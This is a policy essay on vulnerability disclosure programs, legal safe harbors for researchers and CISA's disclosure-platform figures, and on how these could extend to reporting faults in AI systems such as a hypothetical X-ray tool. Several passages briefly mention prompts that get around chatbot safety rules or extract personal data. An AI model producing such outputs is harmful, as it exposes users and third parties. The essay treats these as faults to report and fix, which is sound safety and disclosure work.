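An auditor can check the records that a developer and its hospitals keep. Independent researchers sometimes find faults missing from those records, because they try things nobody at the company thought of. But probing someone else's software can break the law, and reporting a fault usually means admitting to the probing.

Many organizations reduce this risk with a vulnerability disclosure policy, which usually includes a promise not to sue. The promise protects the person who finds a fault, not the company that made the product. That person has normally injured nobody, whereas the maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool would be asking for protection from legal claims by patients its product had hurt. Evidence from cybersecurity can still show whether removing a legal threat reveals more faults.

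### The risk of looking

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets the owner sue. It has no exception for people who mean well. Because software is copyrighted, a researcher who bypasses a technical lock to examine it may also violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

Both laws are less threatening than they were. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) lists the copyright law's exemptions for encryption research and security testing, and a broader one for security research that comes up for review every three years. The Supreme Court narrowed the hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use, and the court held that misusing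 information a person is allowed to access does not violate the Act.

Xiao and colleagues argue that researchers now overlook the law of fraud. They had planned to test how well websites check their users' ages by having volunteers wear simple disguises and show various ID cards. They designed the test to avoid unauthorized access, but they would still have given the websites false information. Testing an AI system often requires similar pretense. For example, a researcher may have to submit applications from fictitious people to find out whether a hiring program treats women worse than men.

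People who report flaws sometimes end up in court. *Research Threats*, an archive kept by the advocacy group disclose.io, includes the case of a German programmer who found a security flaw while examining software for a customer. The vendor denied the flaw, and a court fined the programmer €3,000 for unauthorized access.

### From report to repair

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the US government's civilian networks. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* has an agency promise that it "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research" if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Researchers must go no further than necessary to confirm a flaw, stop if they reach sensitive data, and give the agency reasonable time to fix the flaw before telling the public. They may not knock a system offline or trick staff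 with fake emails.

An agency can authorize outside tests only on systems it has the right to open to testers. If a vendor runs the system, the agency needs the vendor's permission. A hospital would probably also need the vendor's permission to let outsiders test an X-ray tool it had licensed.

In July 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency joined British, Dutch and Japanese cybersecurity bodies in advising software companies on how to handle reports of security flaws. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends that a company reply to the researcher within two or three business days, then work out whether the flaw is real and how dangerous it is. Its programmers should write a fix, look for similar flaws, and ideally let the researcher check that the fix works. The company should then publish an advisory that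 gives the flaw's standard reference number, the affected versions and what customers should do.

The guide also recommends keeping these reports out of the ordinary customer support queue, where staff may overlook them. With the X-ray tool, help desk staff trained to deal with login problems might close a complaint about missed collapsed lungs after confirming that the software was running.

### When agencies had to invite reports

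In September 2020 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to adopt these policies. The order and a memo from the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2021 to publish a policy and until September 2022 to cover every system reachable from the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020). The order is the best natural test of disclosure policies because agencies had to adopt them whether or not they wanted reports of their flaws.

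CISA opened a shared reporting platform in July 2021. A contractor's staff sort the reports and send the valid ones to the agency concerned. The figures below come from CISA's *Annual Report 2022 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform* (2023). Those for the following year come from Greig's *CISA*, a news story about the agency's second report.

| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
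| Reports | 4,091 | 7,058 |
| Valid flaws | 1,330 (32.5% of reports) | 1,094 (15.5%) |
| Repaired | 1,119 (84% of valid flaws) | 872 (80%) |

In the earlier period, agencies took an average of 38 days to repair a flaw. Some of the flaws were of kinds that attackers were known to be exploiting, and the agencies' own scanning tools had missed them.

The drop in the valid share may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier count leaves out duplicate reports and the 2023 count may include them. The repaired share for 2023 may also be too low, since agencies had little time to fix flaws reported in December.

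These numbers show that outsiders found over 2,400 real flaws and that agencies fixed most of them, but not how many reports came in because of the legal promise. Many agencies had no formal way to receive reports before 2020, so there is no good baseline. The order also gave researchers the promise and an address for sending reports at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

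Because the platform opened later, it helps to separate its own effect from that of the promise not to sue. Agencies received an average of three reports, one of them valid, in the quarter before they joined the platform, and 70, 16 of them valid, in the quarter after. Many of these agencies must already have had a policy, since the deadline for publishing one fell before the platform opened. An official at the Department of Labor told CISA that the department's policy had drawn hardly any attention until it joined. At that department, at least, the promise not to sue did little until the department was listed where researchers look for work and somebody was ready to answer them.

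This comparison is also flawed because agencies were opening more of their systems to testing over the same period, and a newly listed agency probably attracts a burst of interest that fades. According to *CISA's VDP Platform annual report explained*, by Bugcrowd, the contractor that sorts the reports, participating agencies averaged 155 more reports in 2023 than the others. But large agencies with many websites may have been more likely to join.

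CISA also estimated how much money the repairs might have saved, assuming that each exploited flaw would have cost $4.35 million, the average cost of a data breach. The actual saving is unknown because nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have exploited.

### How many reports fear prevents

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the hacking law. The research has to be designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results mainly to make products or services safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner gets no protection.

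The policy is a matter of enforcement discretion, so a later administration could withdraw it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it also has no effect on civil suits under the hacking law. The department did say that creating fictional accounts on a hiring or housing website is not enough on its own for federal charges under that law, which should reassure people who test for discrimination. But its definition of research covers the search for a security flaw or vulnerability, and a biased hiring program may have neither.

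Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues observed in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017) that famous lawsuits are only anecdotes, so surveys are a better guide to how many people the law deters. In a 2016 survey of 414 researchers for NTIA, six in ten worried that reporting a flaw privately could get them into legal trouble, yet 92% generally coordinated with the company in some way. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* quotes NTIA's conclusion that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", though it may change how people choose to disclose.

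*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a more recent survey, found similar results among 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who chose to respond. About half had received a legal threat, and 63% of those threatened did not retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats, which could include threats from criminals, had affected what they did.

Interviews provide examples of these effects. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, spoke to 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, and to eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. Some researchers had abandoned projects. Others had found flaws and kept quiet about them, which leaves a private collection of unrepaired flaws that somebody could steal or buy. One researcher said they had turned down a stranger's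 offer of a life-changing sum for such a collection.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that researchers named contract law as a risk far more often than hacking law. Many products' terms of service restrict independent testing or the publication of results. Prosecutors cannot do much about those terms, but a company can waive them. Legal help also matters. One lawyer described vendors who dropped their threats as soon as the researcher had a lawyer.

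None of this evidence gives an estimate of how many more faults would come to light if the law changed. Fear of legal action clearly stops some research, but most researchers seem to report faults anyway, and the Labor Department's experience suggests that a promise of protection will bring in few reports if no staff support it.

### Too many reports, too few repairs

Even before the recent surge in AI-generated reports, about two-thirds of the reports on CISA's platform did not describe a valid new flaw, and someone had to read each one to check whether it did. At the end of 2022, agencies still had 211 valid flaws to repair.

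Organizations can get better reports by choosing who sends them. The Department of Homeland Security invited 726 researchers to test 13 of its systems and paid $329,900 for 235 flaws, or about $1,400 each. It judged 40 of the flaws critical, and few reports needed filtering out.

Offering to pay anyone who reports a flaw can attract worthless reports. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that many other products rely on, ended their cash rewards in early 2026 because of worthless AI-generated reports, according to the disclose.io blog *Running With Scissors* (2026). By July the blog was describing a different problem, that AI-assisted disclosure had overwhelmed software maintainers. The public database of known flaws was already behind, and that spring NIST, the federal standards institute, gave up on adding details to 29,000 entries in its backlog.

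Better filtering can reduce the time wasted on worthless reports, but it doesn't help when reports of genuine flaws arrive faster than programmers can fix them. Programs for reporting AI faults should expect both problems, since a researcher can now have one model test another thousands of times overnight.

Companies can also undermine disclosure by keeping reported flaws secret. The 2026 joint guide advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements, which can stop a researcher from warning anyone if the company doesn't act on a report. It warns that long delays before publication do not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently.

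The guide also discourages silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without mentioning it. Customers then have less reason to install the update. In medicine a silent fix would do further harm. If the maker of the X-ray tool corrected a fault without telling hospitals, they would not know to recheck the X-rays that the old version had failed to flag.

### Protecting companies that share

The United States has also tried protecting organizations instead of individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a law that shields companies from liability when they monitor their systems for attacks and share what they find, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government or each other. The law also protects them from antitrust claims over the sharing and exempts the information from public disclosure laws.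 Sharing is voluntary, and companies must first remove personal details.

This is closer to a monitoring safe harbor, because the organization that supplies the data gets the protection. But the law protects it only for monitoring and sharing, so a customer whose data is stolen can still try to sue it for poor security, the kind of claim that Ohio's cybersecurity defense addresses. The shared information also mostly describes what attackers are doing, whereas an AI developer would have to hand over a record of its own product's failures, which is much more useful to a plaintiff.

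Even with these advantages, the results look modest. The government's automated exchange mostly distributes information that came from government agencies, although companies may share more through private channels. In 2022 Congress passed a separate law requiring certain organizations to report cyberattacks and ransom payments, which suggests that legal protection had not persuaded companies to volunteer everything the government wanted to know.

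The 2015 law has also become unreliable. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November 12. It lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), which warns that companies find it hard to know whether they can rely on the protection. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a further stopgap lasts until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

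An expiry date can be useful in an AI safe harbor because it forces legislators to look at the results. But the statute should keep protecting figures that developers hand over before that date. Otherwise developers would have to worry that plaintiffs could use their honest reports once the law lapsed.

### What people who test AI have asked for

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor for independent research on AI. Xiao and colleagues describe the proposal as a call for legal protection and technical access. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

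The promise about accounts matters more for AI than for most software. A researcher can examine a downloaded program on their own computer for as long as it takes. But many leading models run only on the developer's computers, so the developer can end a study by closing the researcher's account. It might do so without knowing about the research, because a test of whether a chatbot will help with a crime looks just like an attempt to commit one.

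Longpre and a larger group followed this in 2025 with a plan for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form, and developers would run disclosure programs that covered more than security. A central body would pass each report to every company affected, which would be useful because a prompt that gets around one model's safety rules often works on others.

AI companies have adopted some of this. For instance, OpenAI started paying for reports of safety problems in spring 2026. But a company that runs such a program decides which faults count, and someone studying a fault it excludes may have no protection. Standard disclosure policies written for software companies can have a similar gap, because some waive the terms of service only for security research.

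Governments can also protect too few researchers. Britain plans to give some researchers a legal defense under its hacking law, but *Running With Scissors* puts the number it would cover at about 300 out of 69,600. A safe harbor open only to accredited AI evaluators could be just as narrow. The joint guide instead recommends letting anyone report a flaw, whatever their age or nationality.

### Why bias and drift are harder to report

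A good report of a software bug includes the steps that trigger it. The company follows the steps to see the bug, changes the code, and repeats the steps to check the fix. Bias and drift cannot be checked this way, because no single output proves that anything is wrong.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the hypothetical X-ray tool performs poorly on images from older scanners. She collects 20 X-rays from such scanners that show a collapsed lung, and will report a fault if the tool misses three or more. If the tool's sensitivity on those scanners is really 85%, she has about a 60% chance of reporting the fault. If it is 95%, she still has about an 8% chance of reporting one. So if 100 researchers each tested a sound tool on a different set of 20 cases, about eight would report, in good faith, a fault that did not exist.

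To confirm the cause, the developer needs new cases from older scanners, with diagnoses that somebody has checked. Running the same 20 X-rays again would probably produce the same misses, which would confirm only the researcher's count.

Chatbots add another difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 200 attempts. A developer that asked the question 100 times would have a 61% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer, and might dismiss the report. It would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After a repair, the developer would need another 600 attempts without a dangerous answer just to show that the rate had probably fallen.

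If an X-ray tool drifts because a hospital installed a new scanner, it may still work on the developer's own test images. Outside researchers are unlikely to discover the problem, since the X-rays and diagnoses are in the hospital's private records. They are much better placed to find faults they can trigger on purpose, such as an image file that crashes the tool or a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal someone's personal data, so they cannot replace the hospital's own monitoring.

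Repairs are also less certain for AI than for ordinary software. Retraining the tool on images from older scanners could make it worse on newer ones, so the developer has to test it on both. Although few people dispute that a program shouldn't crash, the company and the researcher may not agree on what a repair to an AI system would be. If a hiring program recommends fewer women than men, the researcher may call it biased while the company replies that the applicants had different experience.

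### Adding outsiders to the bargain

A legislature could require a developer to protect outside testers in order to keep its own legal protection. The developer would have to publish a disclosure policy that covered safety faults as well as security flaws. It would also have to waive any terms of service that forbade testing, and promise not to sue good-faith testers, close their accounts or demand secrecy. The policy could still forbid copying patient records or interfering with a tool while a hospital was using it.

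Reports of statistical faults would need different handling from reports of bugs. Here is one possible procedure for the invented X-ray tool.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Report | The researcher gives the version tested, the type of scanner, the numbers of true cases and misses, and how the diagnoses were established |
| Within 3 business days | The developer acknowledges the report |
| Within 30 days | The regulator tests the tool on fresh X-rays from the same type of scanner |
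| After the test | The regulator publishes the result, whether or not it confirms the fault |
| If it confirms the fault | The developer has 30 days to warn hospitals or correct the fault, or it loses its protection |

If the regulator ran the tests for software updates, it would already hold suitable X-rays. To keep the number of reports manageable, it could require any claim about sensitivity to include at least 50 true cases and meet a threshold of six misses, the same threshold a small hospital could use on its archived X-rays. Reports of faults that anyone can trigger on demand would need no minimum number of cases.

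Outsiders would also change the developer's incentives. If the shield covered only faults that the developer had already reported, the developer would lose protection for injuries from any fault that a researcher reported first. It would then have a good reason to look for faults before anyone else did, but an equally good reason to frighten researchers away, so the promise not to sue them has to be binding. Patients lose nothing when a developer makes that promise, and a legislature could require it even if it gave developers no shield.
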